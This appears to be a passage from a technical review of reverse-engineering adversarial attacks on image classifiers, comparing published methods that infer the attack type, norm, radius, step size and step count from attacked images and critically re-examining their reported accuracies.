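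On CIFAR-10, the system scored 94.2%, as high as the network given the true δ. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, it scored 85.5%, compared with 59.4% from the image alone and 95.7% with the true δ. Most of the shortfall came from the two versions of C&W. For the ℓ2 version, accuracy was 66.3% with the residual and 96.4% with the true δ.

The result was reversed for DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, with 75.3% for the residual and 64.0% for the true perturbation. Some of that difference may be chance variation between training runs. But an exact copy of δ couldn't contain more information than δ itself, so the residual probably also contains clues that G learned to extract from the rest of the image. Those clues help identify the attack, but they make the residual unreliable for estimating ε, because its largest entry may be far from ε.

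Souri and colleagues did not try to infer settings either. They ran PGD at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and put the results in one class. They also pooled two values of the constant c in C&W and three sizes of adversarial patch, an attack that changes only a small square of the picture. Their network therefore learned to assign each attack the same class whatever its setting.

*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar design to identify which of 13 attacks was used on an ImageNet photograph. Its restorer combines convolution, which compares nearby pixels, with attention, which relates distant parts of the picture. The full system was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the same classifier without the restorer. A classifier placed after a Wiener filter, a standard noise filter, reached only 67.6%, so generic noise removal can be worse than leaving the image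 alone. Removing the attention part of the restorer lowered accuracy to 78.7%, while removing the convolutions lowered it to 73.6%. Most of the useful evidence therefore seems to lie in small neighbourhoods of pixels, where the marks of the update rules would appear.

Ambati and colleagues also compared the restored images with the clean ones and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.55 decibels, which corresponds to an error of about 6.7 grey levels per pixel value. Their ℓ∞ attacks had radii between 1 and 16 levels, so at the smaller radii the error exceeded the perturbation. They note that the extracted perturbations often show the outline of the photographed object.

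### Writing the image as a sum of known pieces

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, took an approach that allows a proof. They collect training images in a table D_s, with one block of columns for each class of picture. In a second table, D_a, they collect perturbations computed on those training images, with one block for each combination of class and attack norm (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞; the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes). They then look for the coefficients c_s and c_a that

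minimise Σᵢ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢ,ⱼ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂, subject to x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a,

where i runs over the classes and j over the norms. The attacked image has to be a sum of known images and known perturbations. The penalty applies to each block's coefficients as a group, which tends to set most blocks to zero. Ideally one image block and one perturbation block remain, and they reveal the class of the picture and the norm of the attack.

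Many pairs of x and δ add up to the same x′, so this can't work in general. Thaker and colleagues prove that it finds the correct blocks if

γ < θ.

Here γ measures how sparsely the columns of the two correct blocks cover the space they span. It is the largest angle between any direction in that space and the columns, using a definition of angle adapted to blocks. θ is the smallest such angle between the space and the columns of all the other blocks. Recovery is guaranteed when the known examples in the correct blocks are densely spread and those in every other block point well away from them. The true image and the perturbation must also come from spaces with no direction in common, because otherwise part of the perturbation could equally well be part of the image.

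The proof assumes that a new perturbation is a linear combination of those already stored. Thaker and colleagues justify this for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions of the input space. If the region around the attacked photograph also contains training images of the same class, the gradient at the photograph is a linear combination of theirs. This extends easily to a one-step ℓ2 attack, which only rescales the gradient. The argument is less direct for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses the gradient's sign, because the sign of a sum is not generally the sum of the signs.

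In tests on PGD attacks, the method identified the person in 96.3% of attacked images from a set of 38 people's faces under varied lighting, and the digit in 82.8% of attacked MNIST handwritten digits. But it named the attack's norm correctly for only 55.7% of the faces and 51.9% of the digits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. For ℓ1 attacks, it named the norm correctly for 39% of the faces and 36.6% of the digits, little better than guessing.

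One reason for the confusion may be that one-step ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks perturb an image in similar directions. The ℓ2 attack follows the gradient g, and the ℓ∞ attack follows sign(g). If the entries of g are normally distributed, the cosine of the angle between the two is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the angle is only about 37°. This similarity makes the condition γ < θ hard to satisfy.

Thaker and colleagues inferred the attack's norm but none of its numerical settings, and they used a single radius for each norm. Their method estimates the perturbation δ as D_a c_a. A defender could measure the size of that estimate to estimate ε, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

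A defender who knows the norm could send each image to a model hardened against that kind of attack. An earlier method separates ℓ∞ attacks from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but, as Thaker and colleagues point out, does not distinguish ℓ1 from ℓ2. In their MNIST results, models trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks correctly classified 90.3%, 69.2% and 74.6% of the attacks they were trained for, so perfect routing would give an average of 78.0%. Sending everything to the ℓ∞ model gave 73.6%, so recognition would have to be accurate to improve on it, and perfect recognition would add only 4.4 percentage points.

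Sending an image to the wrong model can reduce accuracy more here, because the ℓ2 and ℓ1 models classified almost none of the ℓ∞ attacks correctly. If the defender recognised norms as accurately as Thaker and colleagues' method does, and mistakes about the norm were unrelated to mistakes about the digit, routing would give an average accuracy between about 60% and 67%, depending on which norms it confused. Using the ℓ∞ model for every image would give a higher average.

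### Naming the method or its family

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, sorted attacks into families by the information they need from the victim model. Gradient-based attacks use its gradients, score-based attacks use its numerical scores, and decision-based attacks use only its final label. They argue that a defender who knows the family can infer what information has leaked. That inference can fail, since an attacker may have taken the gradients from a substitute model and learned nothing from the real one.

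Wang and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained a classifier directly on attacked images. For ℓ2, they used C&W, ZOO and Boundary Attack to represent the attack families. ZOO estimates gradients by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the model's scores change. Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original in random steps. For ℓ∞, they used PGD, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which also starts from a misclassified image. In the test listed below, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, replaced C&W and PGD.

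The table also includes the results of Guo and colleagues, who named three attacks and estimated one number for each. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Choices | Images | Accuracy | Random guessing | Numerical setting inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues | 5 attacks or clean | CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 16.7 | None |
| Souri and colleagues | 5 attacks or clean | Tiny ImageNet | 85.5 | 16.7 | None |
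| Thaker and colleagues | 3 norms | Faces | 55.7 | 33.3 | None |
| Thaker and colleagues | 3 norms | MNIST | 51.9 | 33.3 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 families, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 83.4 | 33.3 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 families, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 33.3 | None |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 attacks | ImageNet | 80.1 | 7.7 | None |
| Ambati and colleagues | 3 families | ImageNet | 84.7 | 33.3 | None |
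| Guo and colleagues | 3 attacks | ImageNet | 99.8 | 33.3 | ε or κ |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Ambati and colleagues divide their 13 attacks into gradient-based, decision-based and universal ones (a universal attack uses one perturbation for many images), but their text lists six attacks as gradient-based and their summary table lists nine. With equal numbers of images per attack, a program that always answered "gradient-based" would score 46% under the text's grouping and 69% under the table's. An accuracy of 84.7% is a modest gain over 69%.

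Their 13 attacks also include blurring, reduced contrast and two kinds of random noise, which the system recognised almost perfectly. It mainly confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and C&W with one another, all of which look for very small perturbations. Its accuracy on FGSM rose with the radius, from 74.9% at ε = 2/255 to 94.5% at 16/255.

In Wang and colleagues' ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests, each family contains only one attack, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the attack without learning anything general about its family. Their follow-up experiments suggest that details of the algorithm also leave detectable traces. Wang and colleagues made two variants of C&W, one that estimates gradients from scores and another that starts from a random misclassified image. A classifier told the original and the two variants apart 96.0% of the time. Another separated ZOO from the C&W variant with estimated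 gradients 97.6% of the time. Both attacks are score-based and minimise the same quantity, but ZOO updates only a few pixels at a time.

The perturbations show where some of these differences come from. In one photograph of a horse, 96% of C&W's perturbation fell inside a box drawn around the animal, compared with 69% of ZOO's and 80% of Boundary Attack's. Wang and colleagues also plotted histograms of the pixel changes for the ℓ∞ attacks. PGD's changes formed separate bars, which they attribute to its fixed step size, while HopSkipJump's formed a smooth bell shape. PGD's bars agree with the pattern derived from its update rule, but Wang and colleagues used them only to explain why the methods differ and did not try to estimate the step size α from them.

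### From the method to a number

Guo and colleagues showed that a classifier can do well without a separate estimate of δ if the perturbations are large enough. Before building their full system, they trained an ordinary network on attacked ImageNet photographs to identify which of 15 combinations of three attacks and five victim models had produced each image. It was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The FGSM and PGD radii ranged from 10/255 to 200/255. Even the smallest exceeded the usual 8/255, and the largest would be plainly visible.

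The network also had to predict the attack's setting, which was the radius ε for FGSM and PGD and the confidence κ for C&W. Each setting had 20 possible values, making 300 combinations of attack, victim model and setting. The network identified the whole combination correctly for 94.2% of FGSM images, 63.5% of PGD images and 26.1% of C&W images, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Since it could already identify the attack and victim model almost perfectly, nearly all of the new mistakes must have been about the setting. FGSM is the easy case because ε shows directly in its pixel changes, while κ affects C&W's pixel changes only indirectly.

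Guo and colleagues' full system has two branches. One receives only the attacked image. The other estimates how the perturbation changed the image's feature maps, the arrays of numbers that a network computes from a picture. It is trained to output the difference between the feature maps of the attacked and clean images, so it never produces a δ̂ in pixels. The system combines both branches to name the attack and the victim model, and uses its scores for the attack to help estimate the setting. On MNIST, the perturbation branch reduced the typical error in the setting only from 6.42 to 6.04, which also suggests that a separate estimate of δ adds little when perturbations are large.

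On ImageNet, the system's root-mean-square error was 6.79, a figure that mixes radii, which are measured in grey levels, with values of κ, which are not. This is far better than always answering with the average setting, which would give an error of 50 to 56. Separate networks for the three tasks did slightly worse than the combined system, with an error of 7.33. Guo and colleagues also added clean photographs, whose setting they counted as zero, to imitate a detector's false alarms. The error then rose to 7.21 for the combined system and 11.23 for a separate network.

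For FGSM and PGD alone, with three victim models, the regression's root-mean-square error was 5.96 grey levels. The radii were 10 levels apart, so an estimate had to be within 5 levels of the true radius to be closer to it than to any other. About 60% of estimates would be that close if the errors were normally distributed. Yet on the same attacks and victim models, the ordinary classifier identified the radius, the attack and the model all correctly 83% of the time. Regression may therefore recover the exact radius less accurately than classification, despite Guo and colleagues' argument for it. A few very large errors could also explain the difference, because they would raise the root-mean-square error without much reducing the share of estimates within 5 levels. Guo and colleagues did not report that share.

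## How accurately can the radius be read from an image?

Two earlier studies used smaller radii than Guo and colleagues did. Dotter and colleagues used radii up to 51/255, with results ranging from near perfect to no better than guessing. Nicholson and Emanuele kept their ℓ∞ attacks at or below 8/255 and measured how much estimating the perturbation first helps.

### Telling three settings apart

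Dotter and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and MNIST images with FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, using three victim models trained from scratch (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50). They gave each setting three values and kept only the images that fooled the victim. For each attack and victim, they trained a small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers to identify which of the three values had produced an image. The network received the attacked image but no estimate of δ. Each value had the same number of images, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

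The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as a range over the three victim models.

| Attack | Values to tell apart | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | ε = 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 | 67–70 | 32 |
| FGSM, ℓ2 | ε = 1, 2, 5 | 48–53 | 42–88 |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | overshoot = 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 | 28–36 | 91–100 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | overshoot = 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 | 32–33 | 49 |
| C&W, ℓ2 | learning rate = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5; confidence = 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 | 50–68 | 46–57 |

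C&W has two settings, so guessing would be right 33% of the time if the network had to predict one of them and 11% of the time if it had to predict both.

On MNIST, the network could not tell an FGSM radius of 0.03 from one of 0.2. This is odd because the same kind of network had no trouble recognising FGSM there. When choosing among C&W, ℓ∞ FGSM and ℓ∞ DeepFool, it was right at least 99% of the time on MNIST, compared with 50% to 58% on CIFAR-10. With the ℓ2 versions of FGSM and DeepFool, it scored 66% to 78% on MNIST and 70% to 78% on CIFAR-10. It could also tell which victim model an ℓ∞ FGSM attack on MNIST had used, with 99% accuracy.

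The 67% to 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is better than guessing but low. A radius of 0.2 moves pixels by 51 grey levels and a radius of 0.03 by fewer than 8, a difference most people could see. A network that always recognised one of the three radii and guessed between the other two would score 67%. Dotter and colleagues give only overall accuracies for the settings, so it isn't clear whether this is what happened.

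DeepFool's failure on CIFAR-10 is easier to understand, because the overshoot scales the perturbation rather than setting its length. Overshoots of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 multiply the perturbation needed to reach the class boundary by 1.01, 1.10 and 2.00, and that perturbation differs from image to image. A final length of 1.10 could come from a distance to the boundary of 1.00 and an overshoot of 0.1, or from a distance of 1.09 and an overshoot of 0.01. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the victim model's boundary lies.

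This makes the scores of 91% to 100% for ℓ∞ DeepFool on MNIST surprising. Perturbations on MNIST are larger relative to the image, which should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool's average perturbation at 11% to 20% of the image's ℓ2 length on MNIST and about 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10. But size alone would hardly separate 1.01 from 1.10 unless nearly all the digits needed the same perturbation. The network may have learned roughly where the victim's decision boundary was, since an overshoot of 0.01 leaves an image barely past that boundary. It may also have found some accidental difference between the sets of images.

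### Was the radius missing from the MNIST images?

Dotter and colleagues suggest that the attacks may not be very sensitive to the range of settings they chose, so the resulting images are highly similar. They add that only the magnitude of the perturbation changes for ℓ∞ FGSM, and that their classifier could not distinguish the results.

The first part of this explanation can't be right for FGSM on MNIST, where the radius is visible in the background. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports that, on average, about 150 of a digit's 784 pixels are not zero. The other 634 or so are exactly black. FGSM adds ε to some of these and subtracts ε from the rest, which stay at 0 if the attack keeps pixels in the valid range. If FGSM brightens half of the background, more than 300 pixels will have the value ε, and a program could read the radius by finding the most common value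 above zero. Radii of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to 7.65, 25.5 and 51 grey levels, which are far enough apart that rounding to whole levels would not matter.

On MNIST, attacks can be detected at a third of the smallest radius that Dotter and colleagues used. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) describes a simple test that flagged every attacked MNIST image at radii of 0.01 and above, but also wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. Detecting a perturbation is easier than measuring its radius, however.

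Guo and colleagues' results on MNIST are more direct evidence. Their classifier correctly identified the attack, the victim model and which of 20 settings was used for 98.85% of FGSM images. The radii were 10 levels apart, closer together than those of Dotter and colleagues. The classifier was a ResNet50, a larger network than the one in the earlier study, but Guo and colleagues also retrained the earlier design. With two attacks (FGSM and PGD), three victim models and 20 radii, there were 120 possible combinations, and that design identified the right one for 83.7% of images. If half of those images were FGSM, it was right on at least 67% of the FGSM images, even if it made no errors on PGD. The design can therefore read radii on MNIST, so the original failure probably came from the training or the data.

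One possible cause is a shortage of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how large an FGSM perturbation had to be to fool a network on 90% of MNIST digits. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the perturbation had on average the same length (L2 norm) as the image. An image with 150 fully white pixels has a length of √150, or about 12.2. An FGSM perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by ε has a length of 28ε, so the two are equal at a radius ε of about 0.44. The true figure is somewhat lower because pen strokes have grey edges. For a fully connected network, the perturbation was 39% of the image's length, which gives a radius of about 0.17 by the same calculation.

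FGSM therefore probably fooled few digits at 0.03. Dotter and colleagues discarded the failures and report that all their sets were the same size, so the sets for this test may have been small. DeepFool continues until the label changes, so it would have lost hardly any digits, and the network did well on its ℓ∞ version. The FGSM score was also 32% for all three victims, close to what a network would get by giving the same answer for every image. This explanation is a guess, and Dotter and colleagues left the difference between the two datasets for later work.

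Two of their other observations suggest that the problem was in the training. When they plotted how a network trained on attacks and settings together represented CIFAR-10 images internally, the three ℓ2 radii of FGSM formed clearly separate groups. But the network trained on those radii alone, against the same victim, was right only 53% of the time.

Dotter and colleagues worried that their classifier might be naming attacks only by the size of the perturbation. They binned the images by perturbation size to compare attacks of equal size, but the classes became too unbalanced to support a conclusion. Perturbation size might be a shortcut when the task is to name the attack, but for ℓ∞ FGSM it is the radius itself, so a network that had learned only how noisy an image was should have done well at reading the radius.

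### Fingerprints of the perturbation

Nicholson and Emanuele attacked a single model, a ResNet50, using photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD and Square Attack at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and ℓ2 PGD at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the 0–1 scale. Each combination of attack and radius was one class, and a universal adversarial patch, which has no radius, was the 17th. They kept only successful attacks, which gave 124,156 training images and 52,283 test images made from different photographs. They trained a second ResNet50 to identify the class of each image. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

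They compared three kinds of input to this second network: the true δ, the attacked image itself, and estimates of δ that they call fingerprints. They obtained each fingerprint by reconstructing the image with a standard signal-processing method that needs no information about the attack, then subtracting the reconstruction from x′.

The JPEG fingerprint is the compression residual x′ − JPEG(x′). JPEG writes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed rounding step. Suppose the rounding step is 10, a pattern has strength 40 in the clean photograph, and the attack raises it to 43. Compression rounds it back to 40, so the residual is 3, which is what the attack added. But if the clean strength is 44 and the attack raises it to 47, compression rounds it to 50 and the residual is −3, even though the attack again added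 3.

Photographs already saved as JPEGs start with strengths at exact multiples of the step, as in the first case. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) points out that most image classifiers train on such photographs, and that an attacked image is unlikely to still be one that JPEG could have produced. Recompression could then, in principle, isolate a small δ perfectly, but resizing, cropping or a different compression setting moves the clean strengths off the multiples.

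The same study found that JPEG often undid small FGSM attacks but not larger ones. A large perturbation can push a strength past the halfway point to the next multiple, so some of the attack survives in the compressed copy. If the attack raises a strength from 40 to 47, compression gives 50 and the residual is −3 instead of 7. The residual therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the attack, so its size isn't a direct measure of ε.

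Lower JPEG quality settings use larger quantisation steps. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested JPEG as a defence against FGSM and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Stronger compression weakened the attacks more up to a point, after which they succeeded more often again, possibly because the compression's own distortions confused the classifier. A fingerprint involves a similar trade-off, since larger steps put more of δ into the residual but also more of the photograph. Nicholson and Emanuele tried qualities of 75 and 25 and got almost the same accuracy from both.

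Their other fingerprint uses compressed sensing, which rebuilds a signal from a small number of samples. It takes the values b of a random subset of pixels and looks for a picture that matches them and consists of few wave patterns. It finds the strengths χ that minimise

‖b − SDχ‖₂ + λ‖χ‖₁,

where D turns the strengths into a picture and S picks out the sampled pixels. The first term penalises a picture that does not match the samples. The second adds up the absolute strengths, weighted by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. The fingerprint is then x′ − Dχ. A photograph's broad shapes need few patterns and a perturbation needs many, so the rebuilt picture should leave the perturbation out. It will also leave out much of the photograph's fine texture, and it has to guess every pixel outside the sample.

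Nicholson and Emanuele trained the network four times on each input. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over the four runs, in percent. The last column is for a harder test with four more ℓ2 radii.

| Input to the network | 17 classes | 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| True δ | 99.4 ± 0.15 | 97.18 ± 1.96 |
| JPEG fingerprint, quality 75 | 85.05 ± 0.83 | 72.11 ± 1.65 |
| JPEG fingerprint, quality 25 | 84.49 ± 1.46 | not tested |
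| Compressed-sensing fingerprint | 55.39 ± 1.87 | not tested |
| Attacked image | 54.84 ± 15.62 | not tested |

The JPEG fingerprint recovers about two thirds of the difference between the image and the true δ. Compressed sensing adds nothing to the average, probably because its reconstruction errors mask the perturbation, since even the largest ℓ∞ attack changed pixels by only 8 levels.

The score for the attacked image is an unreliable guide to how much the image reveals about the radius. The four runs had a standard deviation of 15.62 points, so the best must have scored above 62% and the worst below 48%. The same data gave very different results depending on the network's random starting weights, so training caused some of the failure. More fundamentally, the image contains all the information in the JPEG fingerprint, because anyone can compute the fingerprint from it, and a network could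 in principle learn to do the same subtraction internally. The 30-point gain therefore measures how much easier the fingerprint makes the learning, and the 85% reached with it is a lower limit on the accuracy possible from the image alone.

Nicholson and Emanuele also report that networks could classify the attacked images directly when the perturbations were large. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who succeeded on radii of 10/255 and above without estimating δ pixel by pixel.

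### Checks for shortcuts

A network can score well by using an accidental feature of the data, and Nicholson and Emanuele tested for two such shortcuts. One was the new label, meaning the class the victim model gave the image after the attack. If PGD tended to turn fish into aeroplanes and Square Attack tended to turn them into trucks, a network could identify the attack from traces of an aeroplane or a truck. They compared the labels that the two attacks produced at different radii and found very similar distributions. For example, both attacks most often turned the tench, a fish, into the same other class. The new labels seem to depend much more on the victim model's class boundaries than on the attack or its radius.

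The other possible shortcut was image quality. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted each attacked image by its mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) and its structural similarity to the original (a measure designed to match human perception). They saw no obvious clusters for the different attacks, but they do not consider this enough to rule out the shortcut.

Using image quality to infer the radius is closer to measuring it directly than to taking a shortcut. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so its images must form four groups, with mean squared errors close to 1, 4, 16 and 64 squared grey levels at the four radii. The plot also included the patch attack, whose much larger errors may have made these groups appear closer together.

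The experiment always set the PGD step size to ε/100, so a network could also infer the radius by recognising the step size. The true δ might contain a trace of the step size, but the steps are too small to leave one in a rounded image.

### What the joint accuracy hides

An answer in this experiment counts as correct only if both the attack and the radius are right, so the joint score doesn't show how accurately the network predicts the radius alone. A network that makes 15 mistakes on 100 images has a joint score of 85%, but its accuracy on the radius could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. It is 100% if every mistake is only about the attack, such as predicting Square Attack instead of PGD at the same radius, and 85% if every mistake gets the radius wrong.

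The JPEG result of 85.05% therefore gives only a lower limit on how accurately the network read the radius. The patch has no radius and should be easy to recognise. If the network always recognised it and the classes were equal in size, its joint accuracy on the other 16 classes was 84.1%, so it read the radius correctly for at least 84.1% of those images. Nicholson and Emanuele published the results for each class as grids of shaded squares without numbers, which show the pattern of mistakes but not the exact accuracy for the radius.

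A defender who has the true δ can find the radius without a network, by measuring δ's largest entry or its length. Telling apart different attacks at the same radius is harder. Nicholson and Emanuele had thought that PGD and Square Attack, both at 8/255 and against the same model, might produce indistinguishable perturbations. The 99.4% score with the true δ rules that out for the attacks and victim model they tested.

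### Why small radii and ℓ2 radii are harder

With every fingerprint, the network made more mistakes at smaller radii, and more on ℓ2 PGD than on the three ℓ∞ attacks. Much of the difference between the norms comes from the size of the perturbations. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by 0.16 of a grey level, and one with a radius of 2 changes it by 1.3 levels. FGSM at its smallest radius, 1/255, changes nearly every value by a whole level, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Three of the four ℓ2 radii were therefore smaller than the ℓ2 length of the weakest FGSM perturbation in the experiment.

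An ℓ∞ attack changes many pixels by exactly ε, and these changes can stand out in a smooth part of the picture even when the rest is unreadable. An ℓ2 attack limits only the total length of the perturbation δ, so no particular size of pixel change reveals the radius. The defender has to add up changes from the whole picture, and the total includes all the errors in the estimate of δ.

Suppose the fingerprint has an error of one grey level per pixel value, unrelated to the attack. The error alone has a length of 388 levels. Adding a perturbation increases this to 389 for ε = 0.1, 401 for ε = 0.4 and 641 for ε = 2. The largest radius is easy to recognise, but the lengths for the two smaller radii differ by only 3%, and ordinary variation in texture between photographs would easily change the length by that much. A network can also use the pattern of the perturbation, so it could be more accurate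 than the length alone would allow.

Nicholson and Emanuele tested this weakness by adding ℓ2 PGD attacks with radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which raised the number of classes from 17 to 21. Accuracy with the JPEG fingerprint fell from 85.05% to 72.11%. If all classes were the same size and accuracy on the original ones hadn't changed, the network would have classified only 17% of the new images correctly. The new radii probably also caused mistakes on images with the old ones, since the original radius of 0.25 now lay between 0.2 and 0.3. Nicholson and Emanuele report that the network tended to misclassify the ℓ2 images at all but the largest radii. The added radii were both smaller and closer together than the original ones, so it's unclear from this test how much each difference contributed to the errors.

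Accuracy with the true δ fell by only about two points, to 97.18%. The different radii evidently still produced different perturbations, and the JPEG fingerprint lost most of that difference. A real defender might lose it before the fingerprint is even computed, since the changes at ε = 0.1 average only 0.07 of a grey level and rounding could erase nearly all of them.

### Choosing from a list and estimating a number

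An attacker can use any radius, but a classifier can only choose from those in its training data. If the attacker uses 3/255, Nicholson and Emanuele's network can only output 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, an ℓ2 attack or a patch, all of which are wrong. Their ℓ∞ radii also double at each step, so a method can classify them accurately while measuring the radius only roughly. A method whose error was always below 25% of the true radius would pick the right value from the list every time, yet it could estimate a radius of 6/255 as anything between 4.5/255 and 7.5/255.

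Nicholson and Emanuele conclude that classification alone may not work well for estimating a continuous setting. They propose training a network to identify the attack by classification and estimate its radius by regression, much as an object detector classifies an object and uses regression for the coordinates of the box around it. They suggest that the network could also output the number of steps.

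Guo and colleagues built such a system. On MNIST images attacked with FGSM and PGD, its root-mean-square error in the radius was 3.72 grey levels with one set of three victim models and 2.06 with another. If the errors were normally distributed, the estimate would be closer to the true radius than to any other on the list about 82% of the time with the first set and 98% with the second. The ordinary classifier got the attack, victim and radius all correct about 92% of the time with both sets. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence, and the regression's accuracy seems to depend on the victim model.

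Those errors are small compared with a range that extends to 200 levels, but not compared with the radii attackers usually choose. On ImageNet the errors were about 6 levels. For an attack at 8/255, an error of that size could give an estimate of 2/255 or 14/255. The error may well be smaller at small radii, but Guo and colleagues give a single figure for the whole range and tested no radius below 10/255. They also used the same 20 radii for training and testing. Their network produces a continuous number, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would give a sensible answer for a radius it wasn't trained on, such as 15/255.

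Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a continuous measure of attack strength that doesn't depend on a list of radii. They use a score network, which learns from clean pictures to estimate a vector pointing in the direction of small changes that would make an image more typical. The length of this vector, called the score norm, tends to be larger for images that are further from typical. It approximates ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, where p(x) is the probability density of clean images. They attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures with a version of PGD at radii between 0 and 8/255, and the score norm rose with the radius.

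Sun and colleagues used the score norm to improve a defence called purification, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Their version adds more noise when the score norm is higher. They did not convert the score norm into an estimate of ε. To do so, a defender would need to know how much the score norm varies between images attacked at the same radius, because an unusual clean photograph could have a higher score norm than an ordinary attacked one.

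## How accurately can step size and step count be estimated?

The radius limits the size of the final perturbation, so a defender can try to estimate it from the size of the pixel changes. Step size and step count describe how the attack produced the perturbation, and different combinations of them can produce changes of similar size. Goebel and colleagues tried to estimate both from the attacked image alone. Their networks distinguished 8 steps from 16 almost perfectly, but their estimates of the step count were probably less accurate than a constant guess of 12.

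### Training on the ends of the range

Goebel and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and attacked them with FGSM and PGD, using ResNet50 and VGG16 as victim models. Each attack pushed the victim towards a randomly chosen wrong class. FGSM used a step size of 1, 2 or 3 grey levels, which is also its perturbation radius because it takes only one step. PGD used the same three step sizes with 8, 12 or 16 steps, giving nine settings.

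The networks were trained only on the ends of these ranges: FGSM with α = 1 or 3, and PGD with α = 1 or 3 and K = 8 or 16. These six settings, each used against two victim models, gave 12 classes, and clean photographs were the 13th. The middle values, α = 2 and K = 12, appeared only in the test, so five of the nine PGD settings were absent from training.

Each network was a ResNet50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, with its input and output layers changed for the new task. One took the image itself as input (the "direct" method), another took the Laplacian residual, and a third took the co-occurrence matrices.

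For every image, the network produces 13 outputs, one per class. To name the attack, Goebel and colleagues add up the outputs of the classes that belong together, such as all the PGD classes, and choose the group with the largest total. They then estimate a setting by a weighted average over the classes in that group:

P_est = Σᵢ Pᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ yᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the value of the setting in class i, and yᵢ is the network's output for that class.

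Suppose the network classifies an image as a PGD attack on VGG16. Its outputs for the classes in that group are 0.10 for α = 1 and K = 8, 0.30 for α = 1 and K = 16, 0.50 for α = 3 and K = 8, and 0.06 for α = 3 and K = 16. These total 0.96, and the other 0.04 is spread over classes outside the group. The two 8-step classes total 0.60 and the two 16-step classes total 0.36, so the estimated step count is (8 × 0.60 + 16 × 0.36) / 0.96 = 11.0. The same calculation gives an estimated step size of (1 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.56) / 0.96 = 2.17.

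In this way, a network that was never trained on 12 steps or a step size of 2 can still output those values. It cannot output a value outside its training range, as Goebel and colleagues acknowledge. Guo and colleagues used PGD attacks with 100 steps, and Nicholson and Emanuele used 250, but this method would estimate 16 or fewer for both.

### Recognising the settings used in training

The table gives the accuracy on settings that the networks had trained on, in percent, averaged over the groups in each task.

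| Task | Direct | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or attacked | 92.1 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Clean, FGSM or PGD | 91.9 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Clean, ResNet50 or VGG16 | 92.5 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| Clean, or attack and victim model together | 90.7 | 83.4 | 80.8 |
| All 13 classes | 92.8 | 76.6 | 83.5 |

The Laplacian and co-occurrence inputs are better than the image itself for identifying the attack but worse for identifying the victim model. The co-occurrence network misclassified 74.6% of the FGSM images made against VGG16 with α = 1 as the same attack on ResNet50. These errors lower the 13-class score but don't affect the step size estimate, because α is 1 in both classes.

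Goebel and colleagues published confusion matrices, which list how often each network mistook one class for another. Step-count errors can be calculated from these by counting the 8-step images mistaken for 16-step ones and the reverse. On the four PGD settings used in training, the direct network made this mistake for about 0.4% of images, the Laplacian network for 2.2%, and the co-occurrence network for 0.1%.

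### The errors, and a constant guess

The next table gives the root-mean-square errors for all the test settings, including the new ones. The last two rows are calculations for comparison and assume that the test had the same number of images for each setting, which Goebel and colleagues do not state.

| Method | PGD step count | PGD step size | FGSM step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.17 | 0.567 | 0.491 |
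| Laplacian | 3.66 | 0.680 | 0.469 |
| Co-occurrence | 3.42 | 0.535 | 0.509 |
| Always answering the middle value | 3.27 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Right at the ends, but reading the middle value as one of the ends | 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Always guessing 12 steps, regardless of the image, is off by 4 for two thirds of the images and correct for the rest. The root-mean-square error is √(32/3), or about 3.27, which is lower than that of any of the three networks.

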